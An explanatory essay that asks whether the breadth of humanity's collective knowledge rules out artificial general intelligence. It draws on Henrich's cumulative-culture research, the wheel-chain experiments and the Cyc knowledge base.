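# World knowledge and artificial general intelligence: where it would be stored, and whether its breadth limits claims about AGI

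## The question, the terms and the argument from breadth

People routinely make things that none of them could make alone. The usual example is the wooden pencil in *I, Pencil* (1958), by Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets. Read traced one brand of pencil back through its suppliers. The cedar came from northern California and Oregon. The graphite came from Ceylon, and the factory mixed it with Mississippi clay and baked it at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. Each material depended on other trades, such as the miners who dug the ore for the loggers' saws and the cooks who made the loggers' meals. Read concluded that no single person knows how to make a pencil, and that even the president of the pencil company supplies only a tiny part of the know-how.

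The designer Thomas Thwaites tried something similar in practice by building a toaster. He copied a model that sold for £3.99 and cut its hundred or so materials down to five. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, this took nine months and cost £1,187.54, roughly 300 times the shop price. Much of that gap reflects machinery and scale, so it is a poor measure of missing knowledge. The smelting is better evidence of that. Thwaites had expected it to be easy because "we" have smelted iron for thousands of years, as he explained in Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*. He eventually smelted the iron in a microwave oven, another machine that nobody could build alone.

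Some writers argue from facts like these that if human ability rests on a collective stock of knowledge too broad for any one holder, then no single machine could be generally intelligent, or none could far surpass humanity. This is the breadth argument. Whether it works depends a good deal on what its terms mean and on where knowledge can be stored.

### The terms

World knowledge means facts, skills and know-how about the world, from common sense to specialist expertise. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the term more narrowly, for facts and general information not tied to any one remembered event. It divides these into commonsense knowledge (what causes what, how objects move) and domain knowledge such as law or medicine, and it treats skills separately. The breadth argument depends on the wider sense,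 because much of what a furnace operator knows is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder can use but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

Knowledge breadth is how many fields and particulars a store of knowledge covers. It is distinct from how well anyone uses the store, since a national library has enormous breadth but solves no problems. It is also distinct from breadth of ability, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, call "generality", the range of tasks for which a system "reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). Much of the dispute is about how closely the two kinds of breadth are related.

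A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. Someone who has memorised a railway timetable knows when the trains leave, but needs a world model of the railway to work out which trains will run late if a bridge closes. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, value world models because a system that can simulate its surroundings can plan, and can take on a new task with few or no examples.

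Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Accounts of what this requires have differed from the start, with one early definition mentioning knowledge and another mentioning learning. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and rival the human brain. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. That book emphasized learning to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

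Most of the AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn one list of numbers into another. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total (for example, "replace anything negative with zero") and passes the outcome on. With two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, a unit computes *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where *f* is the fixed rule. The adjustable numbers, here *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*, are the network's weights, or parameters. In a language model, the input numbers represent pieces of text, and the output numbers are probabilities for the next piece.

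Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training software feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would shrink or enlarge the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats the process with many more examples. The network learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone typing them in. What it has learned is stored in the weights, usually spread over many of them.

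A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Twenty bits are enough to pick one item out of about a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Bits give a common unit for measuring how much a store can hold. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights; at sixteen bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits, or 350 gigabytes. The network can store at most that much, and experiments are needed to find out how much knowledge fits within that limit.

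### Where knowledge can sit

One place is a single brain, or the weights of a single network. Knowledge held there is quick to use, but it has to fit, and in the human case it dies with its owner. (Engineers can copy a network's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.)

Written records hold far more and last longer, but a reader has to know enough to find the right page and understand it. A dictionary helps little if the reader doesn't know the language of its definitions. An AI system can use written records through retrieval, fetching text or data from a store outside the weights while answering.

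Tools and surroundings also hold knowledge. Thwaites did not need to understand microwaves to use the oven, because its designers had built their understanding into it. Other people hold knowledge too, which a person can get by asking, hiring or trading with them. Much tacit knowledge is available only this way, as are many short-lived local facts that nobody has written down.

These distinctions matter because "the system knows it" can mean that the knowledge is inside the system or only that the system can get at it. Burnell and colleagues face this problem when considering how to test an AI that has tools. They favour testing the whole system, tools included, but admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system can search the internet, the test measures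 searching instead. They say the decision to allow tools should be made separately for each test, and insist only that the human comparison group have the same tools.

### The premises

In its strong form the breadth argument runs as follows.

1. Human ability rests mostly on knowledge held by populations, and only to a small extent on what individuals could work out for themselves.
2. No single system could hold or acquire a comparable stock of knowledge.
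3. General intelligence requires knowledge of that breadth.

Therefore no single system will be generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is meant to make premise 3 believable, and serious evidence supports it, especially the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cumulative culture (knowledge that grows over generations because people copy, keep and improve what others worked out). But premise 1 doesn't establish premise 3. Human ability may have come from a shared pool of knowledge even if a generally intelligent thing doesn't have to contain that pool. No person contains it, as Read argued with his example of the pencil, so premise 3, taken at face value, implies that no human being is generally intelligent either.

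Hartley accepts this in *AGI as Distributed Intelligence*, arguing that each person is only narrowly smart and that people are general, if at all, as a species. This position is consistent, but it does not address what most researchers mean by AGI, because they take an individual person as the standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *A Definition of AGI* that they do not mean "a superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know between them. Four academics at the University of California San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, agree in a 2026 comment for the journal *Nature*. Chen calls it a misconception that AGI must know everything, since "no individual human can do that", according to the university's account of the comment by Erika Johnson. The four conclude that current language models already qualify as AGI.

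How much knowledge premise 3 can require therefore depends on which account of general intelligence it assumes. Three accounts are common. Broad competence means performing well at a wide range of tasks. Efficient learning, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed as the measure of intelligence, means learning new tasks well relative to the prior knowledge and experience a system is given. A human-like profile of abilities means matching people on each of the faculties psychologists distinguish, such as memory, reasoning and perception.

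If the standard is efficient learning, a comparison of two systems should allow for how much each already knows, and premise 3 looks wrong. The human-like profile includes knowledge, but only as much as a person has. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this account requires parity across the full profile, so a machine cannot make up for other weaknesses by knowing more. Premise 3 is most plausible if the standard is broad competence, but even then it depends on the level required. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the grades that Morris and colleagues propose. "Competent" requires the performance of the median skilled adult on most tasks, while "Superhuman" requires performance beyond all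 humans. A system that must beat every specialist at the specialist's own work plausibly does need close to the whole stock of knowledge.

The first difficulty with premise 2 is the phrase "hold or acquire", since a system that holds little might still reach a great deal by retrieval. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, offers a version of the argument that avoids this problem. Bakshi grants that AI systems have access to the products of human knowledge but denies that they take part in making them. A model trained on centuries of court rulings has never decided a dispute, or written an opinion that later judges cited or distinguished. On this view, a single system falls short because it is outside the practice, however much knowledge it can access. Bakshi concedes that it is harder to show that general intelligence needs participation than that it needs the products.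 The more moderate claim, that a civilisation's intelligence is spread over the processes by which it passes on knowledge, seems right, but it does not rule out a machine as capable as a person.

A further argument, from finite resources, gives premise 2 little support even if it is sound. It concerns infinitely many tasks, whereas what humanity knows is vast but finite, and a limit on infinitely many tasks does not show that a finite stock of knowledge is too big to hold. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with limited energy, spreading its effort over infinitely many tasks, has almost nothing left for each. They conclude that true generality is out of reach and that humans do not have it either. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time,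 memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these and handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

### A current statement, and the weaker form

*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) makes a recent version of the argument for general readers. Linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and biologist Jennifer Rodger, of the University of Western Australia, published it on 6 February 2026. They object to claims that AI is about to surpass human intelligence because these claims compare a machine with one person writing an essay or sitting an exam, whereas human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective". Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and diverse, well-coordinated groups can outperform even their most able members.

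This is premise 1, and they support something like premise 2 with facts about data. Around 80% of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. The supply of good human text is finite, and training on text from other AI systems risks amplifying errors. They do not assert premise 3. They argue against the claim that machines will surpass humans, so their argument does not address AGI in the ordinary sense.

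The language figures show that a model's knowledge is lopsided, which counts against a comparison with humanity as a whole but hardly against a comparison with one person, who will know a handful of languages at best. The description of AI systems as processing information "in isolation" is also out of date. Burnell and colleagues, writing a month later, describe systems that use tools, act on their surroundings and may call on other AI systems. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are also inconsistent about what sort of claim they are making. They call the comparison a category error, which no evidence could correct, yet they also say that the idea remains hype "until machines can participate" in collective thinking. The second claim is more useful because it can be tested.

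Their article sits closer to the weak form of the breadth argument, which holds only that the need for knowledge slows or caps a machine's advantage. The weak form needs neither premise 3 nor the unqualified "no single system could" of premise 2, only that some knowledge is slow or expensive for anyone to get. Amdahl's law, from computer science, shows how slow knowledge-gathering can cap the advantage. Let *s* be the share of a project's time spent gathering knowledge at a pace the machine cannot change, and let *k* be the factor by which the machine speeds up everything else. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its former time, so the overall gain stays below 1/*s* however large *k* becomes. If a quarter of the time is spent waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, the project speeds up by less than a factor of four, however fast the machine does the rest. This calculation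 assumes that *s* is fixed, but a better thinker may find a way to learn the same thing from fewer or shorter trials.

One counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form is a matter of degree, so evidence can only make it more or less important.

### Which cases bear on which premise

Premise 1 is about people, and the evidence for it comes from human groups, including explorers stranded in places where local people lived well.

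Several cases test premise 2. Cyc, a handwritten database of common sense, shows how much work it takes for people to put the stock into a machine. Language models take in knowledge through training instead, and systems with search or a lookup memory keep part of it outside the main network. Models trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits test whether knowledge learned in training amounts to a world model. The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about knowledge that only people on the spot possess raises the question of whether anyone could gather the whole stock in one place. The work of some ten thousand AI agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, bears on the word "acquire" because it concerns machines adding to the stock.

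Part of the evidence for premise 3 comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It comes up in a dispute over a 2017 essay in which Chollet argued against runaway machine intelligence, and that dispute also concerns the weak form. The other two cases are tests of general intelligence. Chollet's ARC-AGI is designed to leave out stored knowledge, and the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives general knowledge a tenth of the total score.

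## Stranded explorers: knowledge held by human groups

In 1854 an American lieutenant, Isaac Strain, led a party of 27 men into the forest of the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen, and they ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes what followed. The men ran out of food and could move only very slowly. They could not fish after their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the spears, hooks, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. Separate groups tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but nobody heard them because high-pitched sound carries badly through forest. The Cuna used drums. The men fell ill from eating toxic plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Most of them survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six died of starvation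 or poisoning before a British survey team, travelling in Cuna canoes with Cuna guides, found the other 21.

Henrich points out that monkeys were living off the forest at the time, and that the Cuna had done so for centuries or longer. Strain's men had large brains, language and a willingness to cooperate, but they came from a culture in which people bought fishhooks from a shop, and they did not manage to make one. Henrich concludes that people depend on inherited knowledge even to live as hunter-gatherers, and that their tools and know-how "are not primarily the products of individual brain power". This conclusion is premise 1 of the breadth argument.

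Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) makes the case at length, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes some of its best examples. An Inuit seal hunter has to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell whether a seal still uses it, gauge its shape with a curved piece of antler, and cover it again. The hunter places a bit of down on top, which moves when the seal arrives, and then harpoons the seal without seeing it. Cooking the seal requires a soapstone lamp that burns blubber through a wick made from one particular moss, and drinking water comes from old sea ice, which has lost most of its salt. In Tierra del Fuego, making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and six materials.

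Stories of lost explorers are vivid but imperfect evidence, partly because expeditions that coped seldom become stories. Strain's men also had only a short time, while hungry and ill, to work out what the Cuna had learned over many generations. Their failure shows that reasoning is too slow when a wrong guess about a toad can kill. It doesn't show how far reasoning would get with more time and safer mistakes, or how much reasoning went into the Cuna's methods.

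### Manioc, maize and missing reasons

Henrich's most famous example is meant to answer that last point with a technique that nobody could have reasoned out. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root, and its bitter varieties release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid that comes off, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for a few days before baking them into bread. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this. The early steps remove the bitterness and most of the poison. The wait removes a residue that would cause goitre or nerve damage only after years of eating it, so a cook who skipped the wait would save time and notice nothing wrong. Henrich infers that the practice lasts because people trust what they inherit over their own judgement, and that natural selection favoured this trust.

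The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, accept that the technique is clever and that probably no single cook invented it, but they doubt that people follow it on blind trust. The hard work is in the early steps, and their benefits are obvious because anyone who skips them gets bitter food and is soon sick. The last step takes days but no effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relies on, whether the wait changes the taste. Dufour replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough, with a texture that people prefer, and that they often comment on how well a woman makes it.

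If so, cooks get feedback within days and don't have to take the practice on trust. Mercier and Morin admit that the taste may be acquired, in which case people might have first waited out of conformity and later come to like the result. They suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer. But even if taste fully explains why cooks wait, a cook who waits for a sour flavour still removes cyanide without knowing it. The manioc case is therefore good evidence that a group can hold a solution whose full benefit no member understands, but weak evidence that people copy blindly.

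In a comment on Benquo's LessWrong post *Reason isn't magic* (2019), DirectedEvolution notes that manioc poisoning can cause dizziness and vomiting within four to six hours of a meal, and thinks that careful observation and deliberate tinkering explain the manioc-processing technique better than blind selection does. This is plausible for the early steps, but it explains the wait less well, because the leftover poison does its harm slowly.

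A useful practice can fail to spread when the people who follow it don't know why it works, as happened with maize. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash or burnt seashells to maize, which makes its niacin (a B vitamin) available to the body and prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. According to Henrich, when researchers asked cooks about the ash, the cooks called it their "custom" and said it wasn't necessary. European settlers adopted the crop but not the custom. Slate Star Codex gives the official toll of pellagra in the United States as three million cases and up to 100,000 deaths, and dates the discovery of the vitamins that prevent it to 1937.

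Henrich's supporters are right that this shows the value of tradition, but it also shows a weakness in knowledge held only as habit, since a newcomer cannot tell which parts matter. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a method without its rationale does well until the materials or the surroundings change, and then has no basis for adapting it. Once chemists understood pellagra, millers could prevent it by adding niacin to flour, a remedy that no traditional recipe contained.

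### How a population stores knowledge

All these techniques are products of cumulative culture. People improve the practices they inherit, through mistakes and luck as well as insight, and after enough generations those practices are better than anything one person could devise in a lifetime. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a population linked in this way a collective brain. They argue that its output depends on its size, how well connected its members are, how well they pass things on and how differently they think.

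A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how numbers and copying interact. Suppose that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount *α*. Copies also vary, by an amount *β*, so that now and then a learner outdoes the teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With *N* learners, and a particular bell-like curve for the variation, the best skill in the population changes each generation by an average of

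−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is what copying loses, and the second is what many attempts win back. The skill holds steady when the two balance, which happens at a population of

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

Below that size, the skill decays until it is simple enough to copy reliably. The threshold is about 616 people for a fairly easy skill (*α* seven times *β*) and about 4,550 for a harder one (*α* nine times *β*). An isolated population of 2,000 would therefore keep the easy skill but lose the hard one, even if its members were as clever as anyone else.

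Better copying has a large effect in this model. If teaching cuts the loss on the harder skill by a tenth, the threshold falls from about 4,550 people to about 1,850. The gain per generation grows with the logarithm of *N*, so going from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds no more than going from 100 to 1,000.

Connection matters because *N* counts only people who can see and copy the best practitioner, so two villages of 1,000 that never meet behave like two small populations. But Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a population can be too connected. If everyone hears at once about an early solution, everyone improves that one, and nobody spends time developing rival approaches that might have ended up better. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 and almost vanished after Henry Ford's Model T arrived in 1908. The example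 is debatable, since the Model T won on price and range, and it is hard to know how soon anyone could have built a good enough battery.

People also do much better when they can see which practices succeed. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) had volunteers design virtual arrowheads, scored out of 1,000. In the second round, participants who could see better designs than their own averaged 822, against 626 for those working alone. Those who could see only worse designs averaged 638, not a reliable improvement, even though computer simulations showed that the failures contained usable information. A population that learns this way accumulates a record of what worked but loses much of what it learned from mistakes.

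As evidence on diversity, Henrich and Muthukrishna cite work by Winkler and colleagues on American patents from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where the range of surnames was wider. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Surnames are only a rough proxy for ways of thinking. Inventive people may also move to lively places, so Winkler and colleagues also used chance factors that sent immigrants to some counties and not others, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

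### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the 2004 model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish remains in the older layers of Tasmanian sites but not in the later ones. Slate Star Codex, following Henrich's book, adds that Aboriginal Tasmanians seem to have lost the ability to make fire. Henrich argues that the population was too small and isolated to keep making up for what was lost when people copied skills imperfectly.

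Almost all of this is disputed. The botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that the historical reports do not prove Tasmanians were unable to make fire. The fish bones may be missing because Tasmanians chose not to eat fish, if seals and land animals gave more food for the effort. DirectedEvolution suggests that Tasmanians may have stopped wanting to make fire, but offers no evidence for this.

The general link between population size and tools is also contested. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of tool in larger populations, from 13 on Malekula, with about 1,100 people, to 71 in Hawaii, with about 275,000. Krist Vaesen and three other researchers replied to this line of work in 2016, arguing that the models connect population size to complexity only under implausible conditions and that the predictions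 conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record, including Tasmania's.

Laboratory results support the model more strongly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of experiments and reports that solutions accumulate more readily in larger or partially connected groups, and when people can teach or talk. Group size therefore probably matters, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this because isolation, diet and climate could each explain part of what happened there. Premise 1 doesn't depend on the Tasmanian case. It requires that populations hold the knowledge people rely on, which could be true even if the number of people had little effect on the number of tools.

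### Apes and toddlers

Henrich and Muthukrishna also propose the cultural brain hypothesis to explain why human brains are so large. As useful practices accumulated, individuals who could learn and store more of them did better, so brains grew, which allowed still more practices to accumulate. Human ancestors gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and they argue that the extra neurons were mainly for learning from other people and teaching them, and secondarily for solving problems alone. Eventually there were more practices than even these brains could hold, and people began to divide them among specialists. Computer simulations show that brain size and culture could have driven each other upward in this way, but they don't show that this happened.

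If the hypothesis is right, young children should be better than apes at learning from others before they are better at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, and copying a solution after watching someone use it. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right, while the two ape species got between 33% and 36%.

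The result is evidence against the idea that humans begin life with a general advantage in intelligence. It is weaker evidence about adults, who understand tools better than chimpanzees do. The comparison was also not entirely even, because humans gave the demonstrations and cues in the social tasks to all three species.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes are sympathetic to Henrich's general view, but in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2017) they complain that he never says exactly what "cultural learning" is or how it works in the learner's mind. If it means actively seeking information from others, young rats do it too, since before their first solid meal they find an adult that is feeding and eat the same food. If it means working out what other people want and believe, it fits badly with Henrich's stories of people copying without asking why. Other animals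 also copy the successful or the majority, and ordinary attention and association may be enough to explain this.

Clarke and Heyes also question Henrich's claim that the abilities behind cultural learning are genetic adaptations. They think children may acquire much of the ability to learn from others by being around people who talk to them, imitate them and teach them. The two-year-olds in Herrmann's study had already had two years of this. Clarke and Heyes cite a study of more than 100 infants that found no sign of imitation in the first nine weeks of life, and a twin study in which genes accounted for only 30% of the differences in imitation at age two. This objection to Henrich's mechanism strengthens premise 1 if anything, because it would mean that people get some of their ability to learn from their group, as well as much of what they know.

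### The wheel experiments

Experimenters can directly test whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it better. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi did so with students in Lille, France, in a study published in 2019. The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, allowing 20,736 possible wheels. Two things determine a wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and a lopsided arrangement, with the centre of mass high and forward at the start, gives it an early push.

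The students worked in chains of five, with 14 chains for each version of the experiment. Each student had five tries and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Over the five generations, the average final speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, against a possible maximum of about 154. After their tries, the students were tested on their understanding by predicting which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Their understanding did not improve over the generations, as the first averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47.

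In a second version of the experiment, students could also pass on a written theory. This made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 got one that covered only the spin or only the early push, 18 got something irrelevant, and six got one that covered both. Students who inherited half the explanation understood that half better and the other half worse, apparently because they stopped trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other half.

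In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon describe a problem with the test. Each question offered three answers: the first wheel, the second wheel, or no difference. "No difference" was always wrong, so a student who assumed that the three answers were about equally common would have lost roughly a third of the marks, however much they knew. The Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two longer tests without that option, and added a comparison group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues argue that learners partly rebuild a technique by reasoning about it, which leads them towards good solutions even when the copying is poor.

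A third group ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) again found that wheels got faster while scores on the prediction test rose only slightly. They also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but higher test scores were not. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed from the start, because participants had practised building wheels but were then asked questions about comparing them.

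They also doubt that the experiment can tell us much about how people developed bows or boats. Participants moved sliders on a computer screen, and some did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. All were at a university and had some schooling in physics. They could choose among existing settings but not invent anything. A hunter who makes a bow has handled wood and string since childhood, and needs the bow to work.

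The Lille result still supports a narrower claim, that a design can get much better while measured understanding stays flat, even if understanding often improves too. But the Lille students had some idea of what might work. They beat the 3.3 correct answers expected from guessing, and they mostly tried sensible arrangements, with the weight balanced or shifted towards the side that gives the early push. Without that rough sense, 25 tries per chain would have been a sparse search of 20,736 possible wheels. In *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), an account from Arizona State University, Boyd, one of the experimenters, says that intelligence matters for human adaptation but "is not enough".

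### How much of premise 1 survives

In 2024, Derex and colleagues compared a population with one person who had as much time as the whole population, which none of these experiments did. They had 570 students in Wisconsin play a computer game in which they combined simple materials to discover tools, then used the tools to make totem poles for points. Some students worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each, and inherited the recipes discovered earlier in their chain. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days, keeping their own recipes from one session to the next.

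After 100 minutes of total working time, the people working alone led the chains by an average of 285 points, with a 95% interval of 147 to 423. By the last session, a person working alone needed 3.2 minutes to remake the things already discovered, while a newcomer in a chain needed 8.7. Recipes passed down the chain perfectly, but practice and the memory of what had failed did not. Students who worked at the same time in groups repeated each other's experiments. The chance that a given attempt was new to the group fell from 45% in pairs to 34% in groups of four.

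Derex and colleagues still see value in culture, because working collectively is a way around the limits of individuals, such as short lives, and no laboratory can give one person the centuries that the Cuna had. They also warn that as knowledge accumulates, catching up takes longer, until in theory each generation spends all its time learning what earlier ones knew. Dividing the knowledge among specialists delays that point, but then nobody knows all of it.

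The first half of premise 1, that human ability rests mostly on knowledge held by populations, holds up well. Even Henrich's critics largely accept it, and it does not depend on the Tasmanian case, on people following manioc recipes on blind faith, or on any one theory of how brains evolved. The second half, that individual reasoning contributes only a little, is too strong. People reason about techniques as they copy them, and the Lyon and Gothenburg results suggest that this reasoning helps improve the techniques. The 2024 experiment also suggests that people need the group partly because each person has so little time and has to start again from nothing. A machine may not share those limits, as the case of AlphaGo Zero will show.

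## Cyc: common sense written down by hand

In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began building Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a program meant to contain the common sense that nearly all adults have but rarely state. Each generation of people has to relearn this knowledge, but a machine could keep it permanently once someone had written it in. The project ran for about four decades, and it tests premise 2, the claim that no single system could hold or acquire knowledge comparable to humanity's.

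### The case for knowing a lot

Lenat and his colleague Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University explained the reasoning behind the project in a 1987 conference paper, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their knowledge principle holds that a program does a difficult task well mainly because of its specific knowledge about that task, and that general methods of reasoning matter much less. Their best evidence was Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to build, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allows 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, and rules for reading a mass spectrometer cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry removed some 200,000 more. Rules of thumb for nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left a single candidate, so no search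 was needed.

Programs of this kind, called expert systems, could often perform a narrow task competently with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. Outside that task they failed absurdly. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for example, might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. People cope better. According to the breadth hypothesis, this is because in unexpected situations they fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can look for "leaks", as a plumber would, or simply hit it.

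Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for breadth than for the knowledge principle. Some of it came from language, where a sentence such as "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" is clear only to a reader who knows something about statues and air travel. Some came from AM and Eurisko, two earlier programs of Lenat's that looked for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. Both started well but then stopped finding much that was new, which Lenat blamed on how little knowledge they had to start from. If learning depends on what the learner already knows, somebody has to supply the first large batch of knowledge. The plan was therefore for people to enter a broad base by hand, after which the program could learn faster by reading. When it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would do its own research. They expected all of this to take three decades.

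The plan was feasible only if the amount of knowledge to be entered was fairly small. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at under a million "frames" (a frame is a bundle of facts about one concept), which would cost $50 million and take 200 person-years of work over about ten years. One estimate behind this came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. Another came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who assumed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000 in 200,000 hours. The two estimates are close, but each depends on a guess about what counts as one item.

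### How Cyc stores a fact

Lenat's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, writing down what the author had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some results. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The staff made each statement as general as they could while keeping it usually true, and then translated it into CycL, a formal language based on logic. In logical notation, "people love their children" becomes

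∀*x* ∀*y* ((is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*)).

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". For every *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is the parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use this rule in a worked example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description doesn't mention a smile, so the program needs some more everyday rules:

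- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did it and what they did.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program begins by assuming that the person is not smiling, the opposite of what it has to prove. It then combines statements two at a time. The daughter is the person's child, so the person loves her. She is walking and has never walked before, so she has accomplished something significant. The person sees this, so the person knows about it, is happy and smiles. That contradicts the opening assumption, so the program rejects the assumption and answers yes. It can also print the steps as its explanation.

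Every rule in the chain has exceptions, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Longer chains are riskier. If exceptions occur independently, six rules that each hold 95% of the time all hold about 74% of the time, and a hundred that each hold 99% of the time all hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc mostly doesn't use such probabilities because its builders rarely knew them. It gathers arguments for and against an answer and gives some kinds priority over others, so a rule about gym teachers, who move around a lot, overrides a rule about teachers in general.

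Some rules hold only in certain settings. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" fails in total darkness and during heart surgery. Cyc deals with this by dividing its assertions into microtheories, which are bundles that share the same assumptions. A *Star Wars* microtheory can contain Jedi without contradicting the real-world one, which contains none. Microtheories also save work, since the assertions in one about 2023 don't each have to repeat the date. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

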